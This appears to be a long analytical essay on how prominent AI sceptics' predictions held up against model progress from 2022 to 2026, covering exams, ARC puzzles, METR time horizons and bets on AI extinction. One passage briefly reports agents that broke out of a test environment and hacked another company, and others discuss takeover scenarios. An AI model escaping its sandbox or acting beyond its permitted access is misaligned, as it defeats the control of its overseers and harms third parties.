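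In February 2023 Pinker told the Harvard Gazette that for 25 years he had opened his introductory psychology course with examples of AI's lack of common sense. He feared ChatGPT would make that part of the lecture obsolete, so he tested it. He asked whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon. ChatGPT replied that this was not specified. He concluded that it did not grasp that people live for one continuous stretch and stay dead afterwards.

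GPT-4 came out the next month. Alexander reports that it could add the trophies. Today's chatbots also answer the question about Mabel correctly, though there is no official date for when they began to. Later models may have been trained on the published question, but they also do better on versions with other people, hours and objects, which memory of one interview cannot explain.

Both failures therefore turned out to be temporary. Pinker had treated the Mabel answer as a sign that something was missing from this kind of machine, but later machines of broadly the same kind gave the right answer. These differed from GPT-3 in more than size, since companies had also trained them on human ratings and, later, on problems with checkable answers. That partly supports sceptics who doubted that size alone would be enough. It doesn't support the doubt about counting trophies, because GPT-4 had neither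 of the additions Pinker had suggested.

### The open letters of autumn 2026

Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate on 20 September 2026. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He compared himself to a duellist who fires into the ground, and called formal debates a spectator sport that rewards put-downs. He apologised for any unintended offence and praised Alexander's brilliance, but stood by his statement that most "doomer" scenarios are preposterous, starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips.

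Pinker then restated his case in four arguments. The first was that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He said that people who fear AI instead treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to an all-knowing machine. He noted that his exchange with Aaronson had been about this point.

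Alexander replied on 6 October that he needed nothing so philosophical. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass human beings. He then charged that at each generation Pinker seemed to have thought it implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. He started with a remark from 2019, around the time of GPT-2, then quoted the doubt from 2022. He also cited Mabel and the words "I doubt it will improve exponentially" from the 2023 interview, and answered with a chart of AI's progress since then.

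The charge is too strong as he put it. Pinker wrote in 2018 that programs would surely get better and in 2022 that gadgets would, and someone who doubts exponential improvement may still expect plenty of ordinary improvement. In 2022 he doubted that a bigger GPT would fix the previous one's blunders. A fairer complaint is that he twice mistook a temporary weakness for a lasting one, underestimating AI both times. That is a good reason to give less weight to his next doubt about what the models can do.

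Alexander also defended the idea that intelligence is one quantity. Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern they call *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats and across species of primates and birds. Alexander said the same holds across generations of AI, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without specific training in those skills.

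Pinker had answered the part of this about humans in 2022. He accepted that *g* measures something real but compared it to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. The comparison may help Alexander more than Pinker, because a pedestrian can be right to fear a car with more horsepower without knowing how the engine works, and the case for AI risk likewise requires only a measure of what systems can do. Still, the abilities of today's AI are very uneven. Brooks has documented the slow progress of household robots, which is hard to explain if intelligence is a single power rather than a set of separate gadgets.

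Pinker (2026) published a much longer answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November. He opened with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He reported that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction through AI between one in five and one in three. He also noted that 2027, the year the authors considered most likely, was then about six weeks away.

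Pinker was right to hold the worriers to their dates, as Alexander had held him to his. But the passage he quoted places the killings in mid-2030. The authors gave 2027 as the most likely year for AGI to arrive, and said their median estimates were somewhat later. It will be clear whether they were too early about AGI well before it is clear whether they were wrong about extinction.

*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a parody in the novelist's voice, covers some of what followed. Robbins has Pinker dismiss Alexander's percentages as "moods with decimal points" and argue that AI's need for chips and electricity, which people supply, is insurance against an apocalypse. A parody is weak evidence of anyone's exact position, but Robbins also noticed that the two men agree on a lot. Both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it, and neither wants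 a ban on the present technology.

### Has Pinker changed his reasons?

By 2022 Pinker had conceded, in general terms, that the models had done things he hadn't thought possible. He discounted their later successes in advance by saying that fewer blunders would not bring AGI any nearer. Even if he now also grants that he was wrong about the trophies, that would leave most of his 2018 case intact.

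Pinker still dismisses the risks. In 2018 and again in 2022, he argued that intelligence is a mechanism. His point about chips and electricity goes back to the book, where he wrote that an AGI without human help would be an impotent brain in a vat. The remark about moods is close to his complaint in 2019 that disasters are easy to imagine. The subtitle of his September letter, which suggests that "doomerism may be counterproductive", repeats his worry about fatalism. Four days after the long essay, Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduced an interview with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, a question Pinker first answered in print in 1997.

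Pinker did not look for new reasons as the models improved, but two of his old ones are in tension. In 2022 he wrote that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent and has to come from outside the system. Bostrom starts from the same idea and concludes that a very intelligent machine could have a terrible goal. Pinker avoids this conclusion by arguing that intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals sensibly and working out what people mean. This has the same gap as Brooks's argument, because a system can understand what people want without having the goal of doing it. If goals do come from outside, the risk depends on whether developers give the system the goals they intend. They now do this largely by training, which is less exact than writing an instruction.

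Pinker suggested one thing that would count against his view when he noted in *Enlightenment Now* that no AI program had yet made a move towards taking over the lab or enslaving its programmers. The agents that Hinton pointed to in 2026, which broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, came closer to such a move than anything Pinker could have known about in 2018. He could fairly answer that they were badly supervised tools pursuing a task, with no wish to rule anyone, but people who accept Bostrom's argument are worried about exactly that kind of system.

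### Chomsky's stubborn John

On 8 March 2023, six days before GPT-4's release, Chomsky and his colleagues Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in the New York Times. They argued that a program that finds patterns in huge amounts of text is nothing like a human mind, which learns from very little and looks for explanations. Such a program might predict that an apple will fall, but a person can also explain why and say what would happen to other objects in other circumstances.

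Their test sentence was "John is too stubborn to talk to," which English speakers understand to mean that nobody can reason with John. The three writers warned that a language model may well take it to mean that John refuses to talk to other people. Since "John ate" means that John ate something or other, a model could wrongly infer by analogy that John is too stubborn to talk to someone or other. They said this was because these programs cannot explain the rules of English syntax.

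Readers who tried the sentence on ChatGPT soon reported that it gave the right meaning. The reason given for expecting failure has not held up either. In *Large Linguistic Models* (2023), Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes found that GPT-4 could analyse the structure of sentences and draw the tree diagrams that linguists use. But Chomsky and his two co-authors had only said that a model "may well" fail, and Chomsky has never counted good performance as evidence about the mind. In his view, a machine could get every sentence right and still teach linguists nothing about why human languages are the way they are.

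The essay did make a testable claim, that children are born with limits on the grammars they can learn, while language models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small models on ordinary English and on altered versions that no human community would speak, such as one with the words shuffled and one whose grammar depended on counting words. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently. This counts against Chomsky's claim about models, although they lacked the absolute barrier to learning the altered versions that he thinks children have.

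Chomsky doesn't fit neatly under any of the headings for risk, because the essay does not dismiss extinction. Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that machines might one day overtake human minds, but that the dawn of that day was "not yet breaking". They feared that a mistaken idea of language and knowledge would corrupt science and ethics. Chomsky had a stroke in June 2023 that left him struggling to speak, and his public comments on AI largely end there.

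### Bender's octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one speaker.

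The octopus handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult they have invented, it can get by with something like "great job", because the reader will supply the meaning. Then the speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with two sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never encountered bears or sticks. Bender and Koller defined meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate by them. They concluded that a system that learns only from the form of language, the words themselves, cannot learn meaning.

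The story contains two claims. The first is that the octopus understands nothing. No reply could refute this, since Bender and Koller can always say that the reader supplied the meaning. The second is that a system without understanding will fail when it needs to say something new and useful. Evidence now weighs against this claim, since chatbots give sensible advice about bears and can help to design a catapult.

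The octopus had only two castaways' messages to learn from, while a language model is trained on a great deal of text about bears. Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained on form alone. They allowed that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with other data that tied it to the world. Today's chatbots learn from pictures and from people's judgements of their answers as well as from text, so their success does not contradict the argument as stated, but it does make the argument much less useful for predicting what AI will do.

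Bender's best-known phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which she wrote with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper called a language model a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance) because it stitches together sequences of words by probability "without any reference to meaning". It also warned about the energy used in training, the prejudices that models absorb from the internet, and how easily they can produce false but convincing text. Gebru and Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team, lost their jobs in the dispute over the paper.

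These warnings have held up better than the octopus argument. Developers still struggle with confident falsehoods, and the invented cases the lawyers cited are what the four authors would have expected. They overestimated how much the lack of meaning would limit the models, but they identified real harms when many of the models' admirers paid little attention to them.

Bender has dismissed the fear of extinction since at least March 2023, when she and her three co-authors responded to the open letter that Bengio signed. They said it was dangerous to be distracted by fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse while companies were already harming people. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna went further, describing "AI" as a marketing term and chatbots as machines for extruding synthetic text. They treated promises of salvation from AI and predictions of doom as forms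 of the same hype.

Bender dismisses catastrophic risk on two grounds, both of which she held before ChatGPT: the machines don't understand anything, and attention belongs on the harms they do now. The second is a judgement about priorities, so no advance in AI's abilities can refute it. The first is less reassuring than she thinks, since "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" itself describes damage done by systems that understand nothing. To rule out a catastrophe, she would have to say that such systems cannot plan, break into computers or persuade people well enough to cause one, and those claims about capability can be tested on later models.

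## Exams and reasoning tests, 2022 to 2026

Exams are a clearer test of doubts about AI than conversation is, because examiners set the questions and the pass mark before any model answers. But a model's training data may have included the answers. And although a person who passes a law exam can usually also read a contract, a model that passes may not be able to.

When a machine passes an exam, critics often set a harder one, and AI's supporters then accuse them of moving the goalposts. The accusation is fair if the critic had treated the old exam as decisive and dropped it only because a machine passed, but not if the new exam fixes a flaw in the old one, such as leaked questions, or if the critic had said in advance that a pass would prove little.

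### Bryan Caplan's midterm

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, was never impressed by game-playing programs. He thought chess was unimportant and Go even dumber, and he told friends to let him know when AI was good at Dungeons & Dragons. In January 2023, when his inbox was full of praise for ChatGPT, he gave it the midterm from his latest labour economics course. He had predicted a C-, the grade he usually gives students who repeat slogans without much comprehension. It scored 31 out of 100, a D, he reports in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*.

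Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, thought later models would do far better, and he and Caplan made a bet, with terms set out in *AI Bet!* (Caplan 2023). By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each, and will mark them as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI earns an A or A- on at least five of them, and otherwise Caplan does. Caplan was doubtful because he reckoned that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver.

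GPT-4 came out that March and scored 73 on the same midterm, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and an even chance of an A by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. One of GPT-4's answers still said that licensing car mechanics need not raise their wages, which Caplan considers a mistake in basic supply and demand. Barnett marked the exam separately and also gave it an A, but wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he was not yet sure GPT-4 was good enough to win the bet.

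Caplan had published the midterm with his own model answers in January, so he suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on them. Friends assured him it had not, but Caplan, who compared himself to doubting Thomas, checked by giving it an exam for a completely new course. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) reported that it got 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class.

Caplan named a possible flaw in the first result, ran a second exam that could have confirmed it, and accepted the outcome. A weakness remained, because some questions asked what Caplan himself had argued, and one reader complained that he took off marks for answers that disagreed with his politics.

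Some people dismissed the exam itself, including Tyler Cowen, Caplan's colleague and an admirer of ChatGPT. When Caplan asked whether the next version would do much better, Cowen told him that his tests didn't count for anything. Caplan insisted that they showed whether someone could apply what they had learned, which made it hard for him to call GPT-4's A meaningless.

Caplan did not concede the bet itself that March, because he still gave himself a 10% to 15% chance of winning through luck. If the six results are independent, that corresponds to a chance of nearly 90% that the AI gets an A on any one exam. He had taken even odds in January, so he must have thought then that he would probably win. Few of Tetlock's experts changed their estimates that much after one surprise. In late 2023 Caplan told Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the results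 showed Barnett was right.

### Caplan and the end of the world

Caplan did not change his view of extinction risk, and GPT-4's good marks in economics gave him little reason to, because his argument was about control. Years before ChatGPT, when Vox asked 17 experts about the dangers of AI, he answered that AI was no scarier than the people behind it, because they design it to serve them, like domesticated animals. Econlib quotes his conclusion that scenarios in which AI turns on mankind are "just paranoid".

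He made much the same argument to Wiblin in 2023. He said people want machines they can correct, so he saw a less than 1% chance that by 2060 there would be machines pursuing their own goals that their makers could not edit at will. He added that if such machines existed and had found a way around the off switch, he would be many times more worried. So he has named evidence that would count against his view, but it concerns what companies build, which exams can't test.

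Wiblin also asked about an AI that could guide ten biology students through making a deadly virus. Caplan accepted that AI might double the danger but thought the danger was small to begin with. He argued that a group with perfect instructions would still need laboratories and materials.

Caplan's other argument also relied on a base rate, that people have often predicted the end of humanity and have never been right. He acknowledged Scott Alexander's objection that anyone can pick a different base rate, such as how many people new weapons tend to kill, but replied that giving up on base rates altogether would mean giving up on learning from experience. However, people can only consult the record of doomsday predictions if all of them have failed, so it would look just as reassuring if humanity had merely been lucky.

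Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to this style of argument in 2016, after Caplan asked why people who feared one disaster didn't worry about others. In *So Far*, Yudkowsky accepted that technology had been good for a long time, but wrote that if telescopes showed an asteroid on its way, nobody would expect rising living standards to deflect it. He wanted Caplan to say which step was false in the causal argument, which is much the same as Bostrom's. Caplan's remarks about designers wanting control are only a partial answer, because they don't establish whether designers will get it.

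Caplan (2017) also made a bet with Yudkowsky, whose fear he called "fanciful". He paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance, since Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. In April 2026 Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, announced a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colburn, who receives $250 and must pay back $500 if he loses. Caplan still scoffs at extinction through AI, and noted that Colburn had accepted a far worse deal than Yudkowsky's, with under four years to run.

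Neither bet reveals much about how small Caplan thinks the risk is. If he could otherwise earn 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would have grown to about $129 by 2030. He comes out ahead on average if the chance of being repaid $200 is above 129/200, or about 65%, so someone who put the risk of extinction at 30% could have taken his side in 2017. For the 2026 bet, the same calculation allows a risk of extinction of up to about 46%. Colburn's side is more informative. He is in effect borrowing at 21% a year above inflation, which makes financial sense only for someone who thinks the world will probably end.

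The terms also favour Caplan, because he wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, even if AI has taken permanent control.

Yudkowsky was half joking. In a comment under Caplan's announcement, he explained that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he hoped to use Caplan's luck to keep the world in existence. One of his lost bets was that AlphaGo would not beat Lee Sedol, so the best-known worrier about AI had also underestimated it, and that mistake gave him no reason to worry less.

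Caplan lost an earlier bet about AI six years before its deadline, but still doubts that AI will transform the economy soon. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan compares it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times the 2024 level or at most half of it, and otherwise pays $1,000. Quadrupling in twenty years takes growth of about 7% a year. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes Caplan's second bet with Barnett, in which Caplan wagers that world output will not rise more than 30% above its previous peak in any year before 2043.

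### Noriko Arai and the University of Tokyo

In 2011 Noriko Arai, a mathematician at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, launched a project to build a program that could get into the University of Tokyo, the country's most selective. Applicants sit a national multiple-choice exam and then the university's own papers, which require written answers. Her team aimed for a high mark on the national exam by 2016 and a place at the university by 2021. They called the program Todai Robot, after the university's Japanese nickname, and wrote separate software for each subject.

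On a mock national exam in 2016, the robot scored 525 out of 950, compared with about 438 for the average candidate. Its score was high enough for many Japanese universities, and it ranked in the top 1% on a mock version of the University of Tokyo's mathematics exam. But it could not read well. In one English question, a man on the way to a bookshop stops to tie his shoe, and candidates were asked what his friend had just said. The robot missed the correct answer, which was that his shoelace was untied.

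Arai gave up the goal in November 2016, after concluding that more data and better versions of the same methods would not produce reading comprehension. In 2018 she broadened the argument in a bestseller whose title means "AI vs. Children Who Can't Read Textbooks". She wrote that computers only calculate, and that mathematics can express only logic, probability and statistics. She argued that meaning cannot be reduced to those, so AI running on computers will never grasp it, and the singularity, in which AI surpasses people and improves without them, will not come.

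This is a dependent dismissal of the fear of superintelligence, although Arai had other serious worries about AI. She had tested thousands of Japanese pupils and found that many could not understand sentences from their own textbooks. She feared that AI would take routine work from people who read too poorly to do anything else, and that an economic depression might follow.

Her conclusion about methods did not last long. In November 2019 a team led by the telecoms company NTT, working within her project, used neural language models to score 185 out of 200 on the national exam's English paper. Later tests used general chatbots not built for Japanese entrance exams. The Tokyo company LifePrompt has given ChatGPT the national exam every year since 2024.

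| Year | System | Share of marks on the national exam |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Todai Robot, mock exam | 43% |
| 2016 | Todai Robot, mock exam | 55% |
| 2024 | ChatGPT | 66% |
| 2025 | ChatGPT | 91% |
| 2026 | ChatGPT | 97% |

The ChatGPT figures come from IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* and cover the subjects that applicants to one of Tokyo's humanities programmes usually take, so they are not strictly comparable with the robot's. According to the Inquirer, LifePrompt blocked access to search engines, and in 2026 ChatGPT got full marks in nine subjects and its lowest score, 90%, in Japanese.

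ChatGPT also passed the University of Tokyo's own entrance exam and outscored every human applicant, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026). Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026) reports that it got 503 out of 550 on the science track, against 453 for the best human. Models from Google and Anthropic also beat the best applicants. GPT-4 had failed two years earlier. ChatGPT was weak on essays, and Academic Jobs gives its mark in world history as 25%.

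A machine has therefore done what Arai set out to do, five years after her original deadline and by a method she had thought inadequate. In her book, the robot's failures, such as a missed question about a shoelace, were the main evidence that machines can't read, so full marks in nine subjects have to count as some evidence that they can. She could still reply that the machine doesn't grasp meaning, because her argument from mathematics doesn't depend on the score. But setting aside the Tokyo exam now would mean changing the standard after a machine had met it, at least for the claim that machines lack the practical ability to read.

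Arai has since concentrated on human readers. In her 2025 book, *Shin dokkairyoku*, she treats the arrival of ChatGPT as another reason to teach people to read precisely. That is sensible advice, since people need to notice when a fluent answer is wrong. In the book she neither withdraws her case against a singularity nor gives a new reason for it. Her fear about jobs looks more justified now than it did in 2018.

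### François Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras and was then working at Google, argued in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, that AI would not rapidly improve itself beyond human control. He reasoned that intelligence is always specialised for some environment, that most human ability comes more from culture and tools than from individual brains, and that people with extraordinarily high IQs seldom achieve extraordinary things. He added that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments. Yet he argued that it advances at a roughly steady pace even as the number of scientists grows rapidly, because each discovery is harder than the last.

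Yudkowsky published a reply within days. He pointed out that a mind doesn't need to be good in every imaginable environment, only in the actual world, where human brains gave people an enormous advantage over chimpanzees. Chollet's argument about diminishing returns is more robust, and AI's success at exams does not weaken it. But that argument does not rule out disaster, since AI could become dangerous through ordinary, steady progress.

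In 2019, Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new, and published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to measure this.

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one of the easier puzzles, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background, and the second is the same except that any black area the lines completely enclose has turned yellow. Most people see this in seconds. A program has to get every square right, and memory doesn't help much, because every puzzle has its own rule and Chollet kept some of the puzzles secret.

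For years machines did badly on Chollet's ARC test. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the tasks, and ordinary language models did worse. In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered a million dollars in prizes, the largest of which was for an open-source program that reached 85% with limited computing power. That month Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had probably set AGI back five to ten years by drawing everyone towards language models.

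Six months later, on 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 75.7% within the contest's cost limit for such tests, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet, who had helped check the result, called it a genuine breakthrough and said people would have to revise their intuitions about AI. But he said o3 was not AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. The higher score cost thousands of dollars a puzzle, compared with about five dollars for a person. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher for under $12 a puzzle.

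| Version | What the solver does | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Finds the rule behind pairs of grids | 87.5% for o3 in December 2024; 96% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several rules that interact | About 3% for o3 in spring 2025; 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learns to play unfamiliar games without instructions | Under 1% for the leading models at launch |

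Machines took five years to pass 85% on the first version of ARC-AGI and barely a year on the second. Chollet had been working on the second since well before o3, and he knew the first had defects, including puzzles that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of simple rules. He has said the series will end when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, at which point AGI will have arrived. On that definition, each new version is ordinary science, since its purpose is to find what machines still can't do.

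In the June 2024 interview, Patel asked whether a model that reached 80% on ARC within a year would mean that AGI was on its way. Chollet said quite possibly, though he would want the model to be trained only on very basic knowledge. OpenAI trained o3 on far more than that, including many of the public ARC puzzles, so it did not meet the condition he had set in June. Still, he gave such a score more weight in June than he did in December.

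In 2025 he said he had cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five, because the new models could adapt to problems they had not met before. In 2026 he still expected it around 2030. This is a clear concession about ability from a prominent sceptic, but it is partly consistent with his old doubt about method, since he thinks o3 succeeded by searching through possible lines of reasoning, which a plain language model does not do.

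Chollet's view of the danger has changed much less. In 2018 he wrote that he worried about companies and governments using AI to manipulate people through social media, not about a runaway superintelligence. In interviews in 2024 he described intelligence as a tool without goals of its own, which would become dangerous only if someone combined it with autonomy and aims. Neither argument depended on AGI being far away, so he can consistently hold both while expecting AGI in 2030. The argument about autonomy is less reassuring than it was, because companies now sell systems that work for hours on goals people give them. A system might also fall short of Chollet's definition of AGI, failing a puzzle a child could solve, and still be able to do great harm.

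### Melanie Mitchell and what the scores mean

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has long argued that people read too much into AI's test results. In January 2023 Christian Terwiesch, a professor at the Wharton business school, reported that ChatGPT would have earned a B or B- on his MBA final, with an A+ on one question about finding the bottleneck in a factory. Mitchell gave ChatGPT the same problem with a different story, and it failed, though a student who understood bottlenecks would have solved both versions.

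Comparisons with people can mislead too. OpenAI said that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated American bar exam. The researcher Eric Martínez showed in 2024 that this ranking compared GPT-4 with February candidates, many of whom had already failed once. He estimated that, among first-time takers, GPT-4 was nearer the 62nd percentile overall and below average on the essays. This lowers GPT-4's ranking, but its score was still a pass.

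In one experiment, Martha Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and GPT models puzzles such as "if *abcd* changes to *abce*, what does *ijkl* change to?", then repeated them using a scrambled alphabet that they showed to the solver. People did almost as well as before, while the GPT models did noticeably worse, as one would expect if they relied on having seen the normal alphabet so often. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the difficulty was counting along an unfamiliar list, and that GPT-4 solved such puzzles when it could write and run code.

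Mitchell's group then rewrote Chollet's test as ConceptARC, published in 2023. It has sets of simple puzzles that each depend on one idea, such as "inside" or "above", so a solver who understands the idea should get most of the set right. People averaged 91%, compared with about a third for GPT-4. In 2025 the group tested newer models, including o3, and the best matched people's accuracy when given the grids as text. The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer, and found that the models relied on superficial shortcuts much more often than people did.

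The models got far fewer grids right when given them as images, yet they often described the intended rule correctly and then failed to carry it out. Accuracy therefore understated the models' ability on images, whereas it had overstated their ability in the other format.

Mitchell's new tests follow from a complaint she was making before machines passed the old ones, so she was not moving the goalposts. ConceptARC is, if anything, easier than ARC, and she published the results that favoured the machines. Her examples have less practical force now, because chatbots routinely handle reworded business problems. As the systems improve, a critic who still finds them using shortcuts has to explain why the shortcuts matter.

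Her doubts about extinction have a different basis. In a 2019 *New York Times* article she argued, much as Brooks and Pinker had, that a superintelligence would have the common sense to see that people objected to its plans. In Quanta Magazine in December 2022 she questioned whether a being's intelligence is separable from its goals and values. In the Munk Debate of June 2023 she opposed the claim that AI is an existential threat. Her reasons concern the nature of intelligence, as most of Pinker's did, so an AI passing an exam does not refute them. Her recent work has been about how to measure AI and gives no new reason to be less worried about extinction.

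Her evidence gives more reason for concern than her conclusion suggests. Companies decide whether a model is safe to release partly by testing whether it can do dangerous things, such as help make a weapon. If a model can find the right rule and still score badly because of the format, as o3 and the others did with pictures, a low score on one of those tests does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

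## Coding and autonomous agents, 2022 to 2026

Unlike an exam question, which takes minutes and contains everything needed to answer it, a professional programming job requires finding the right few lines among thousands of files that other people wrote, changing them, and working out what the change has broken. In 2022 language models could suggest the next line of code or a short function. By 2026 they worked as agents, which run programs, read the results and decide what to do next until a job is finished.

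The first realistic tests supported the doubters. In October 2023 a group at Princeton published SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects, and the best model solved 2% of them. Two years later Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 81% of a smaller set that programmers had checked for faulty problems. The problems were public, though, so models may have seen some of the answers in training. The percentage also doesn't measure how big a job a model can handle.

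### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures this in human working time. It pays skilled programmers to do each task and records how long they take, then gives each AI system six attempts at the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve of this form:

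chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the system should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often take it for the length of time a system can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. Success also depends on more than a task's length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

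The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024 it has doubled every three to four months. The slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and the faster one by 8 to 16.

By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, because it had too few tasks that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update published in November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

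The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a consistent error in the human times could make any single horizon off by more than a factor of two in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. The step from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to five hours, so some early doublings required less improvement than later ones.

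### Who writes the code

In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. A year later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI was writing about 90% of the code at his company.

These shares overstate how much of the work AI does, because someone still has to decide what to build and check that it works. Writing code with AI also does not always save time. In a trial METR reported in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many developers declined tasks they might have to do without AI, which made the results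 hard to interpret.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI development across the company. Its main finding, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were rising about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

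### Programmers who doubted the agents

Rodney Brooks wrote in 2017 that programs understood code less well than a beginner does. Gary Marcus offered in 2022 to bet that AI would not reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert by 2029. Some professional programmers continued to doubt AI's coding ability for much longer than Brooks did.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that agents did not yet work well enough to employ like an intern. He thought fixing them would take about a decade. He had just written a small language-model program, largely by hand, and found agents of little use for it because the code was unlike the code they were trained on. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from doing about 80% of his programming himself in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents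 in December.

Karpathy conceded the point about programming within three months, but he had not dismissed the risks before then. In the October interview, when he still thought agents were ten years off, he said he expected people to gradually lose control and understanding of what AI systems were doing. Because he was worried about a slow process, doubting that agents would work soon gave him no reason to worry less.

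George Hotz, who became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone and now runs an AI company, dismisses the risk. In September 2025 he wrote that the best way to think of an AI that writes code is as a compiler, the kind of program that has translated programmers' instructions into machine code since the 1950s. He accepted that the tools had succeeded but treated their success as less significant. The comparison fits a model that turns a description into a function better than it fits an agent, which, unlike a compiler, chooses its own route to a goal.

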